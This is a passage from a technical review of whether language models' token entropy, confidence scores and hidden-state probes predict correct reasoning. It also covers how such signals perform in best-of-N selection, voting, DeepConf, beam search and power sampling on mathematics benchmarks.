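On AIME 2025, the average curve for correct traces fluctuated at first, then declined towards zero, while the curve for incorrect traces stayed flat and noisy. The next table shows each selection rule's average accuracy (%) over the four mathematics benchmarks, calculated here from Gwak and colleagues' rounded figures.

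| Response chosen | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 37.0 | 29.0 | 53.0 |
| Lowest mean entropy | 39.5 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| Highest self-certainty | 39.5 | 27.0 | 54.5 |
| Fewest jumps | 42.5 | 32.5 | 55.3 |
| Highest variance | 43.0 | 28.0 | 52.8 |

On all three models, choosing the trace with the fewest jumps gave higher accuracy than the average response or the lowest-entropy trace. Choosing for high variance helped on only one model. The lowest-entropy rule became less accurate as the number of samples grew. On AIME, Qwen3-8B's accuracy under that rule fell from 63% with three samples to 60% with five and 56% with ten, while its average accuracy across responses was 67–68%. The fewest-jumps rule gave 73%, 69% and 72% for the same sample sizes.

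This is the best evidence among these studies that the shape of the entropy curve carries information about quality, because every choice is between responses to the same question. Length could still explain the result, since Gwak and colleagues count jumps without dividing by the number of steps, which favours traces with few steps. Comparing their rule with simply choosing the shortest trace would show how much the entropy adds.

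Style also affects the scores. When Gwak and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning to a listener, variance rose and jumps became rarer. In their main results, both are associated with correct traces, but here accuracy fell from 67% to 63% for Qwen3-8B and from 41% to 37% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A prompt can evidently shift the scores in the direction associated with correctness without improving the reasoning.

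### Choosing training data

In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li and colleagues counted high entropy as a sign of quality. Written as a formula, their high-entropy sum is

HES = Σ Hₜ, summed over the 0.5% of tokens in the trace with the highest entropy

Training on the top fifth by this score gave 31.3% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for mean entropy, 26.0% for the mean over only the high-entropy tokens and 29.2% for the summed entropy of all tokens.

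To separate the score's effect from that of length, Li and colleagues divided the traces into short, medium and long groups and trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths of each. The highest-scoring fifth gave a result of 15.6% among short traces, compared with 5.5% for the lowest. Among medium traces, the results were 24.3% and 16.6%. The score made almost no difference among long traces, where the results were 25.2% and 24.9%.

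These groups still mix different problems. To avoid this, Li and colleagues ran a further experiment in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem and was then trained on a selection of the correct ones. They selected either from all the solutions pooled together or two for each problem. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Selected from | Highest HES | Longest | Random | Lowest HES |
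|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct solutions together | 28.4 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Correct solutions to each problem | 30.1 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 27.3 |

The gap between training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring solutions shrinks from 17.6 points to 2.9 when the solutions are to the same problem. Most of the effect therefore comes from which problems enter the training set. A low score mainly identifies problems that are too easy to teach the model much. The remaining gain of about one point over random selection is better evidence that the solutions themselves differ. Length does not explain this gain, since the longest solutions did no better than random ones.

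When the same score is used to test correctness, a higher value suggests a wrong answer. Qwen3-14B answered competition problems 512 times each, and its incorrect responses had a substantially higher average score than its correct ones. The two uses differ because solutions in the training data have already passed a check or come from a curated source, so a high score there means that someone managed to solve a hard problem. In unchecked responses, a long series of uncertain choices is more often a sign that the model is having difficulty with the problem.

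## Signals of correctness in the model's hidden states

Every score discussed so far comes from next-token probabilities, but a model might also compute information about its chance of success that these scores miss. Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest this, because a small layer applied to a model's hidden states ranked reworded responses correctly when token probabilities did not. Researchers have since trained small classifiers on hidden states to predict whether an answer is right, and these usually beat the confidence scores tested alongside them. It is less clear whether the classifiers detect good reasoning or mainly easy questions.

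### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier or regression that uses hidden states to predict a property of the text, such as whether the answer is right. Researchers fit the probe to examples with known outcomes and leave the language model unchanged.

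The model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state. Because 4,096 numbers determine more than 100,000 logits, one could usually recover nearly all of that hidden state from the logits. The complete output distribution therefore retains most of the information in the last layer at that position. Entropy retains much less because it reduces the distribution to one number. Comparing a probe with entropy thus largely means comparing a formula fitted to data with a fixed one, although a probe can also read earlier layers.

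### LiLaVe and output confidence

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, compared a probe with output confidence on the same benchmarks. The probe, a verifier called LiLaVe, predicts whether a finished response has the right final answer. For each benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,000 training questions at a mix of five temperatures. The researchers collected hidden states from five layers at the last 16 tokens of each response. Decision trees convert each hidden state into a probability that the answer is right, and LiLaVe averages the 80 probabilities.

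The table gives AUROCs. The log-probability score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the last few tokens, and the researchers chose the number of tokens that worked best on each benchmark. For stated confidence, the model rated its answer from 1 to 10. The reward model is a separate Llama 3.1 8B that another group fine-tuned on more than 250,000 examples.

| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Log-probability | Stated confidence | Reward model |
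|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K questions rebuilt from templates) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic-p2 (two extra clauses) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe beat log-probability on every benchmark, even though the choice of how many tokens to sum over favoured log-probability. On linear equations, summing log-probability over the last eight tokens or fewer gave an AUROC below 0.5, so the model was wrong more often when it was more confident in those tokens. A probe can learn this kind of inverse relationship from labelled examples.

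The log-probability figures come from one greedy response per question, so they measure separation between problems. Piotrowski and colleagues also sampled up to 16 responses to each question and weighted the votes by LiLaVe's scores, which gives evidence about separation within problems. Weighted voting beat plain majority voting on all four benchmarks, though only slightly on the two GSM-Symbolic sets. Choosing the highest-scoring response worked less well than weighted voting, and with many samples it did worse than plain voting.

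### Predicting success before the answer is finished

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe on hidden states to predict the value of a partial response, meaning the probability that continuing it will lead to a right answer. They cite the link between logits and soft Q-values as motivation, not as proof. They trained the probe to match its prediction at each token to its prediction at the next, and its final prediction to the outcome. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and found that less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state were enough to predict value. They call these numbers value neurons, by analogy with brain cells that track expected reward.

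In the main comparison, the probe's input was the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Across four models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, MATH-500 and the science questions of ARC, the average AUROC was 0.67 for value neurons, 0.52 for stated confidence and 0.48 for the log-probability of the most likely first token. The last is a weak baseline, because the first word of a solution usually has little to do with its answer. Question length, which requires no access to the model, reached 0.62 and scored higher than the value neurons on both benchmarks for the smallest model. Xu and colleagues also reported the value neurons' scores at whichever pruning level worked best. When the probe was instead applied at the end of the completed response, its AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on the Minerva mathematics problems.

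Another probe predicted how much each paragraph changed the chance of success. The researchers estimated this change by sampling continuations from before and after the paragraph. They used the probe to guide a search in which the model proposed four next paragraphs and kept the one with the highest score. Average accuracy on MATH-500 across three models was 72.3% with the probe, 67.3% with P(True), 66.1% with random choice and 64.2% with mean log-probability.

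Problem difficulty can't explain that result directly, since the four candidates always continue the same partial solution. But the margins are uncertain, because on one model choosing at random scored 77.3% and greedy decoding 69.6%, which suggests a lot of noise. Without retraining, the same kind of probe raised GSM8K accuracy from 90.7% with greedy decoding to 94.4%.

*Internal Value Functions* applies a similar idea to large reasoning models, using hidden states to predict how likely a partial trace is to reach the correct answer. It reports that this method performs as well as or better than separate process reward models while using much less compute. That comparison shows that hidden states can replace a compute-intensive judge, but not how they compare with entropy.

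Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, used regressions to predict from one response how often Qwen3-4B would solve the same mathematics problem in its other attempts. Predictions from hidden states late in the reasoning had a correlation of 0.82 with the measured success rate, compared with 0.78 for mean token entropy, 0.57 for hidden states at the end of the question and 0.49 for response length. Combining entropy with both sets of hidden states gave 0.83. Entropy is therefore nearly as good as late hidden states for measuring how hard a problem is for the model, at least when researchers fit both to labelled data.

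### Why a probe can beat entropy

A probe trained on answers labeled for correctness can learn which hidden-state patterns accompany right answers on a given task. It can give no weight to uncertainty about wording and more weight to features that separate sound solutions from unsound ones.

A model's hidden states can also encode how likely the model is to succeed, which token entropy doesn't measure. Suppose a model drops a minus sign and then solves the resulting equation correctly. Each later line follows predictably from the one before, so entropy stays low. If the hidden states contain a sign that something is wrong, a probe trained on similar failures could detect it.

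### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for this level of expected success in Qwen3-8B without using labelled mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the rule. In the next paragraph, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B's hidden states before and after the point where the text satisfies the rule:

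value axis = average over conversations of (mean hidden state after − mean hidden state before)

A text scores highly if its hidden states point in the same direction as this axis. The axis separated tokens before that point from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95 on rules that the researchers had left out when building it.

They then had the model answer 455 AIME questions and asked it repeatedly whether each answer was correct. The axis separated the questions where the model mostly answered yes from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75, so it tracks the model's stated confidence, which is often a poor guide to correctness. The score also dropped just before the model wrote phrases such as "wait" and changed course.

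A test on 225 programming problems came closer to measuring correctness. Correct solutions scored higher on the axis, on average, than altered versions. The separation was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines (Cohen's d of 1.05) and next largest when they replaced variable names with single letters (0.69). Logical bugs and syntax errors were harder to detect. But a program still works if its variables are renamed consistently, so the axis seems to respond partly to how orderly or familiar the code looks. Token probabilities would probably also be lower for disorderly or unfamiliar code.

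### Difficulty, length and wording

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) objects that most successful probe studies do not control for problem difficulty, which probes can also predict from hidden states. LiLaVe's results are open to this objection because, on MATH, probes on the first few tokens of a response predicted correctness better than chance, before the model had done any real reasoning.

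Simple features of the text can do as well as a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a pooled test in which two kinds of probe scored below a length-based rule in all 20 runs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. Before the answer appeared, hidden states in these models predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for log-probabilities combined with features of the question.

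The study also compared paired right and wrong responses to the same question. The probe picked the right response in 71% of 237 pairs, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked it in 76%. In 78% of the pairs, the right response stated its final answer later than the wrong one, so both methods may have been detecting how close the response was to finishing.

LiLaVe can also score solutions written by another model. When Llama 3.1 8B read MATH-500 solutions written by Phi-3.5-mini, a probe on Llama's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for a probe on Phi's own hidden states. On GSM-Symbolic, Llama's probe did better, with 0.83 against 0.79 for Phi's. Most of the signal is therefore available to a different model that reads the text, and little of it need be exclusive to the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution.

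### New tasks and the need for labels

A LiLaVe probe trained on GSM8K transferred well, with an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.87 on linear equations. A probe trained on MATH reached only 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.53 on linear equations, below the 0.78 and 0.81 that log-probability achieved.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found a similar limit when they probed intermediate answers within reasoning traces. A probe trained on GSM8K with the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on MATH. The GSM8K probe's AUROC fell to 0.56 on the logic puzzles of KnowLogic, although even a probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67.

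Entropy originally appealed because it needs no answer key, and a probe that has to be trained on labels loses much of that advantage. LiLaVe needs only 5,000 labelled responses per benchmark and about 15 minutes of training on an ordinary processor, but those responses have to include enough correct ones. Gemma 2 2B solved only about 5% of MATH problems, and LiLaVe's AUROC there was 0.53, barely above chance. For proofs or essays that no program can check, a developer would have to train the probe on other tasks and hope it transfers.

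### Changing the hidden states

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so some researchers intervene on the hidden states. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo to zero. Average accuracy on MATH-500 across four choices of layer fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. In one layer, the intervention cut GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% but hardly affected two tests of factual recall.

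These neurons matter for reasoning, but damaging any essential part of a model would lower its accuracy, whatever that part represents. Factual answers are also short, so small disruptions can accumulate less than in a long solution. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

Jiang and colleagues instead steered Qwen3-8B by adding the value axis to its hidden states. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that its answer was correct and less likely to backtrack, while steering towards low value had the opposite effects. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the axis influences how confidently the model behaves, but it doesn't show that the confidence is justified.

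Their further experiments show how training can shift this internal signal for reasons unrelated to correctness. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train 50 models to pick a particular word from a list. The preferred word then had the highest value score in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When told to use their preferred words as names in a program, such models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they did when steered towards high value.

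Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, they report that disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers. But the model only had to check a result against a target stated in the prompt, which is much easier than judging an argument whose conclusion is unknown.

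### Whether the signal comes from pretraining

Some of these mechanisms seem to exist before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained value probes on the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models that other groups had produced from it with reinforcement learning. Their overlap figures imply that the base model shared about 44% of its top 1% of value neurons with each of the other two models, compared with 1% expected by chance. But because the models share an origin, the same neurons may have large activations in all three, which could produce this overlap even if those neurons do not represent value. Lee and colleagues also found that the model they started from had components similar to their verification mechanism.

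Post-training may strengthen the signal. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than on a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. But LiLaVe reached 0.88 on MATH-500 with Llama 3.1 8B by reading several layers and tokens, so part of the difference may come from the probe's design. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the value axis comes from pretraining or post-training.

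Pretraining plausibly leaves information in hidden states that helps predict success, but these experiments don't establish that it produces a general signal of whether a model's reasoning is sound. A stronger test would give base and post-trained versions of one model the same correct and incorrect solutions to each problem, then try to tell them apart using a probe trained only on other kinds of problems. If the probe worked on the base model, this would support the claim that pretraining teaches models something about value. That result would not make low entropy a better measure of reasoning, because the probe would still need labelled examples to extract the information that entropy leaves out.

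## Choosing and searching among answers by confidence

Probes need labelled examples, so most methods that try to improve answers without an answer key use token probabilities instead. The methods below leave the model's weights fixed. Some choose among finished responses, and others steer the model towards more probable text as it writes. Unlike simply measuring confidence, both approaches optimise for it, though less strongly than training does.

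### Best-of-N selection and voting

In best-of-N selection, a program samples N responses to a question, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Majority voting also uses N responses but not the scores, so the two methods take equal compute at the same N. Kang and colleagues compared them this way with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using self-certainty as the score. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems and on CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of short programs.

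| Method | LiveBench-Math, N = 8 | LiveBench-Math, N = 32 | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 64 | CRUXEval, N = 8 | CRUXEval, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response with a readable answer | 17.7 | 17.7 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Highest self-certainty | 20.9 | 22.0 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 22.5 | 26.3 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| Borda vote, p = 1.2 | 23.2 | 26.7 | 58.9 | 64.1 | 47.9 | 50.9 |

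Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty was better than taking the first one, but it did worse than voting in every comparison. On MATH, voting's lead grew from 4.0 points with 8 samples to 6.7 with 64. Voting does better because it uses how often each answer occurs. If a model gets a question right in 60% of its samples, a vote over 64 samples will be right more than nine times in ten. The most confident sample will be right that often only if the confidence score separates right from wrong responses much better than the scores measured so far.

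The last row combines both kinds of information. Borda voting ranks the responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank r

(N − r + 1)^p

votes for its answer. With p = 0, this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a very large p, the top response decides alone. Suppose the most confident of six responses gives the answer 7, the next two give 12 and the last three give 15. Best-of-N returns 7 and a majority vote returns 15. With p = 1, the answer 7 gets 6 votes, 12 gets 5 + 4 = 9, and 15 gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so 12 wins.

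Averaged over all the settings in the table and two more on GSM8K, Borda voting with p = 1.2 scored 56.5%, against 56.1% for a plain vote. This small gain depends on p. On MATH, the best value rose from 0.5 to 1.2 as N went from 8 to 64, and with p = 2 and 64 samples, accuracy fell to 60.0%, below the plain vote. Kang and colleagues recommend trying several values of p, which requires some questions with known answers.

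Confidence is more useful for tasks such as programming, where voting is impractical. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, choosing by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and its results improved with more sampled answers.

### DeepConf and the least confident stretch

An average over a whole trace can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed DeepConf in *Deep Think with Confidence* to find such passages. It defines confidence at each token as minus the average log-probability of the k most likely tokens, a measure similar to self-certainty but limited to those k tokens. DeepConf averages this confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest window average. One variant uses the mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages instead, and another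 uses only the last 2,048 tokens (the tail).

The program then keeps only the most confident traces, usually the top 10%, and takes a vote among them, weighting each vote by the trace's confidence. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces for each problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them, so every method in the next table was applied to the same traces. HMMT is a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Figures are accuracy in per cent.

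| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Vote weighted by mean confidence | Top 10% by mean | Top 10% by lowest window | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
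| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Average of all 23 settings | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

Weighting the votes made almost no difference, probably because traces for the same problem have similar confidence scores. If one trace scores 15.2 and another 14.9, their votes count nearly the same. The filter produced both the gains and the losses, helping DeepSeek-8B a great deal on HMMT but lowering Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 by up to 8.6 points.

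The paper's headline result is 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is an improvement of about one problem. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 draws of traces, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few problems.

The table also gives little evidence that the weakest passage is more informative than the mean. The lowest-window score beat the mean by half a point on average, but the two are level without GPT-OSS-120B's results on HMMT. Token position mattered more. Filtering by the first tenth of the trace lowered average accuracy to 81.9%, while filtering by the last tenth gave 84.6%. This fits Prabhudesai and colleagues' finding that confidence early in a response hardly correlates with accuracy.

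Fu and colleagues also tested the lowest-window filter in 20 settings on four mathematics competitions. Keeping the top 10% of traces raised accuracy in 12 settings, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in 8, by up to 4.7. They attribute the losses to problems where the most confident traces reach the same wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% was safe but raised accuracy by only 0.17 points on average.

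DeepConf's stronger advantage is that it generates fewer tokens. In its online version, the model first writes 16 complete traces, and the program sets a confidence threshold that the top tenth of them would pass. The program then stops any new trace as soon as the confidence of a window falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or when the model reaches the limit of 512 traces. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used 49 million tokens and reached 97.9% accuracy with this method, compared with 323 million tokens and 97.1% for the full vote.

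Part of that saving has little to do with confidence in the tokens, because a plain vote could also stop once its answers agree. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote used 200 million tokens. Abandoning weak traces cut this to 140 million, and stopping on agreement cut it to 66 million. Fu and colleagues compare DeepConf with a vote that always uses all 512 traces, so the saving over a plain vote that also stopped on agreement would be smaller than reported.

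### More samples

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples N grows, voting converges on the model's most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong. Additional samples only reduce the noise in the count, so they stop changing the result once that noise is negligible.

Best-of-N selection does not settle as the number of samples grows, because each extra sample is another chance to find an unusually high score. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are faulty in a way that gives them the highest confidence, such as repeating one line. They barely affect a vote, but best-of-N returns one of them 1% of the time with a single sample, 47% with 64 and 99% with 512.

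Some real scores behave this way, though less extremely. In Kang and colleagues' tests on LiveBench-Math, self-certainty was the only score for which accuracy kept improving up to 64 samples. With perplexity, entropy and the other scores, accuracy levelled off or declined after 16. Gwak and colleagues likewise found that choosing the lowest-entropy trace became less accurate with more samples.

The largest decline came when Kang and colleagues averaged the self-certainty of all responses with the same answer and picked the answer with the highest average. On MATH, accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64, below that of a single response. More samples bring more answers that occur only once, and a single response can have a very high score, while the average for a common answer stays near the middle. Adding up the scores instead favors answers that occur more often, and this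 gave 63.5%.

In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the response with the highest log-likelihood from 32 samples was less accurate on mathematics than voting over 16. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.4% with selection and 78.9% with voting, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.0% and 67.0%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 42.0% and 46.2%.

A selection method can only return an answer that the model sampled. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines methods that override the majority vote, counting the wrong answers they correct separately from the correct answers they replace with wrong ones. The three open reasoning models in the study sometimes sampled no correct answer to a competition mathematics problem, which limited what selection could achieve.

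### Searching for the most probable text

If probable responses tend to be good, one might search for the most probable response instead of sampling. Translation researchers tried this before large language models became common, normally with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the most probable few at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, and it seemed natural to blame bad output on such misses.

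Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, made it feasible to search exactly for a model's most probable translation. Adding a word to a translation can only lower its probability, so their program abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German and measured quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations (higher is better).

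Beam search that kept ten partial translations missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, yet it scored 30.3, while exact search, which always finds that output, scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. Among sentences longer than 40 tokens, it was almost always empty.

An absurd output can be more probable than a good one because the probability of an output shrinks with each added token. If each token of a good 40-token translation has a probability of 0.75, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. An end marker at the very start with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 makes the empty translation ten times as probable. The empty translation is then the most probable single output, even though the model would almost never sample it.

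Correcting for length helped only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the results were just above that limit. Dividing the log-probability by length gave translations of about the right length, but exact search with this correction scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, below the 37.0 for beam search without it. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems depended on their search making the right number of mistakes.

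Beam search fails differently on longer, more open-ended text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from the web. Beam search produced dull text that often repeated the same phrase until the length limit. In their main example, however, keeping 64 or more partial texts in the beam caused the output to stop immediately, much as it had with the translation models.

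Loops have high probability because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, which Holtzman and colleagues found for nearly every phrase they tried. Entropy therefore falls as the text gets worse. Text written by people was less probable than the output of beam search, and its probability went up and down from word to word.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loops. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue that the training objective gives too much probability to repeats and common words. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trace the loops to repetition in the training data, and they suggest that earlier remedies worked because they all penalised that repetition.

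Sampling from the full distribution also caused problems, because the many rare tokens have enough combined probability that one is occasionally chosen and makes the text incoherent. To produce text about as probable as human writing, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. Kang and colleagues later used the same method.

### Why the most probable response is unusual

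The most probable outcome can be quite unlike a typical one. If a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But the probability of that sequence is only about 1 in 38,000. In practice, nearly every run of 100 tosses contains around ten tails. Each such sequence is less probable than all heads, but there are trillions of them.

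The all-heads sequence has a negative log-probability of 0.105 per toss, while a typical sequence has about 0.325, the entropy of the coin. Similarly, a response with a mean log-probability far above what the model's entropy implies is unusual for that model. It lacks the less predictable tokens that ordinary text contains, such as a name, a new number or a change of method.

A typical response isn't necessarily correct either. But a model learns from text that mostly conveys information, and text without any surprises usually conveys very little. Searching harder also tends to select text whose probability the model has overestimated, so small errors, such as giving the end marker slightly too much probability, can change which response the search returns.

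Maximizing probability probably does less damage in mathematics problems than in stories, because mathematics problems constrain the output more. Most recent methods also stop well short of the maximum, since they sharpen the distribution and then sample from it.

### Lowering entropy one token at a time

Agarwal and colleagues, who also used entropy minimisation to train models, tested a version called EM-INF that leaves the weights alone. At each position, it treats the logits as adjustable numbers and changes them by gradient descent to reduce

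max(H, δ)

where H is the token entropy and δ is a floor, usually between 0.1 and 0.5. If the entropy is already below the floor, nothing changes. Otherwise, 5 to 15 small steps lower it, and the program samples a token from the result. The extra computation is tiny compared with running the model.

Each step changes a token's logit in proportion to p(log p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy. Logits rise for tokens with probabilities above exp(−H) and fall for those below it. For the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, this threshold is about 0.28, so the first two logits rise and the other two fall. Lowering the temperature also concentrates probability but keeps all tokens in their original order, whereas EM-INF always keeps the top token first but can reorder the rest. This happens because a very rare token's p is so small that its logit hardly moves, while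 the logits of more likely tokens can fall below it.

On five mathematics benchmarks, EM-INF raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 44.2% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and from 19.6% to 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On UGPhysics, a set of university physics problems, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.5 points. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which lowers the temperature at each position until the entropy reaches a target. It did better than EM-INF on mathematics for two of the three models.

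The reason for these gains is unclear. The baseline already used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its most likely token. Greedy decoding removes the remaining randomness, but it averaged 40.8% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lower than EM-INF. EM-INF's advantage over greedy decoding therefore can't come from lower entropy.

EM-INF also beat a majority vote over four samples on average for all three models, and on one competition benchmark it took about a third of the time. But four samples at a temperature of 0.1, the paper's default setting, would be nearly identical, so voting among them could help little. Kang and colleagues' results, which use more samples at a temperature of 0.6, better show how well voting can work.

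The most quoted result is on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 10.7% of the main problems with EM-INF and 4.6% without it. GPT-4o solved 9.2%. The reported scores are all multiples of about 1.54, which implies that there were 65 problems, and that Qwen solved seven with EM-INF and three without it, while GPT-4o solved six. On the easier subproblems, Qwen with EM-INF reached 27.1%, well behind GPT-4o's 35.4%.

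### Power sampling

EM-INF and low temperature sharpen one token at a time, without regard to what comes next. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the distribution over whole responses instead. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete response y to an exponent α greater than one and rescales the results to add up to one:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

Karan and Du prove that this differs from sampling each token at a temperature of 1/α. For example, suppose the first token of a response is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation. B has six, all equally likely, so each complete response that starts with B has a probability of 0.1.

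With α = 2, low temperature squares the probabilities of the first token, giving 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B. After rescaling, B has a probability of 0.69. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete responses. A's only response gets 0.16, and B's six responses get 0.01 each, or 0.06 in total. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.73.

Neither calculation identifies the correct token. If B's six continuations are six wordings of one right answer, power sampling moves probability away from that answer, while a majority vote would choose B with 60% of the votes. If they are six different wrong answers and A is right, power sampling helps, but a vote would also choose A, with 40%.

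Ji and colleagues put the difference into a formula. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token x is proportional to

p(x)^α · ζ(x)

where ζ(x) is the sum of p^α over every way the response could continue after x. The first factor is low-temperature sampling and the second looks ahead. For α = 2, ζ(x) is the chance that two independent continuations would come out identical, word for word. It is 1 for A and 1/6 for B, which reproduces the 0.16 and 0.06 above. Power sampling therefore favours tokens after which the model has little left to decide, and like entropy, it cannot tell freedom of wording from doubt about the answer.

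The paper's example makes the method look safer than it is, because it assumes that the more predictable approach is also the more accurate one. In the example, a model either plans, with probability 0.4, and is then right 95% of the time, or guesses, with probability 0.6, and is then right 55% of the time. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling leads to a guess in 84% of cases, while sampling from the power distribution favours planning and gives the right answer in 86%. If the labels "right" and "wrong" were swapped, the probabilities would stay the same, and sampling from the power distribution would give the wrong answer in 86% of cases.

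Nobody can add up all possible responses, so Karan and Du sample approximately with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model drafts a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version y′ in place of the old version y with probability

min(1, [p(y′)^α · q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α · q(y′ | y)])

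Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. More probable text usually replaces less probable text, but the reverse can also happen, so the method does not simply climb toward the most probable text. After ten attempts at replacement, the model drafts the next block. On MATH-500, the method used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

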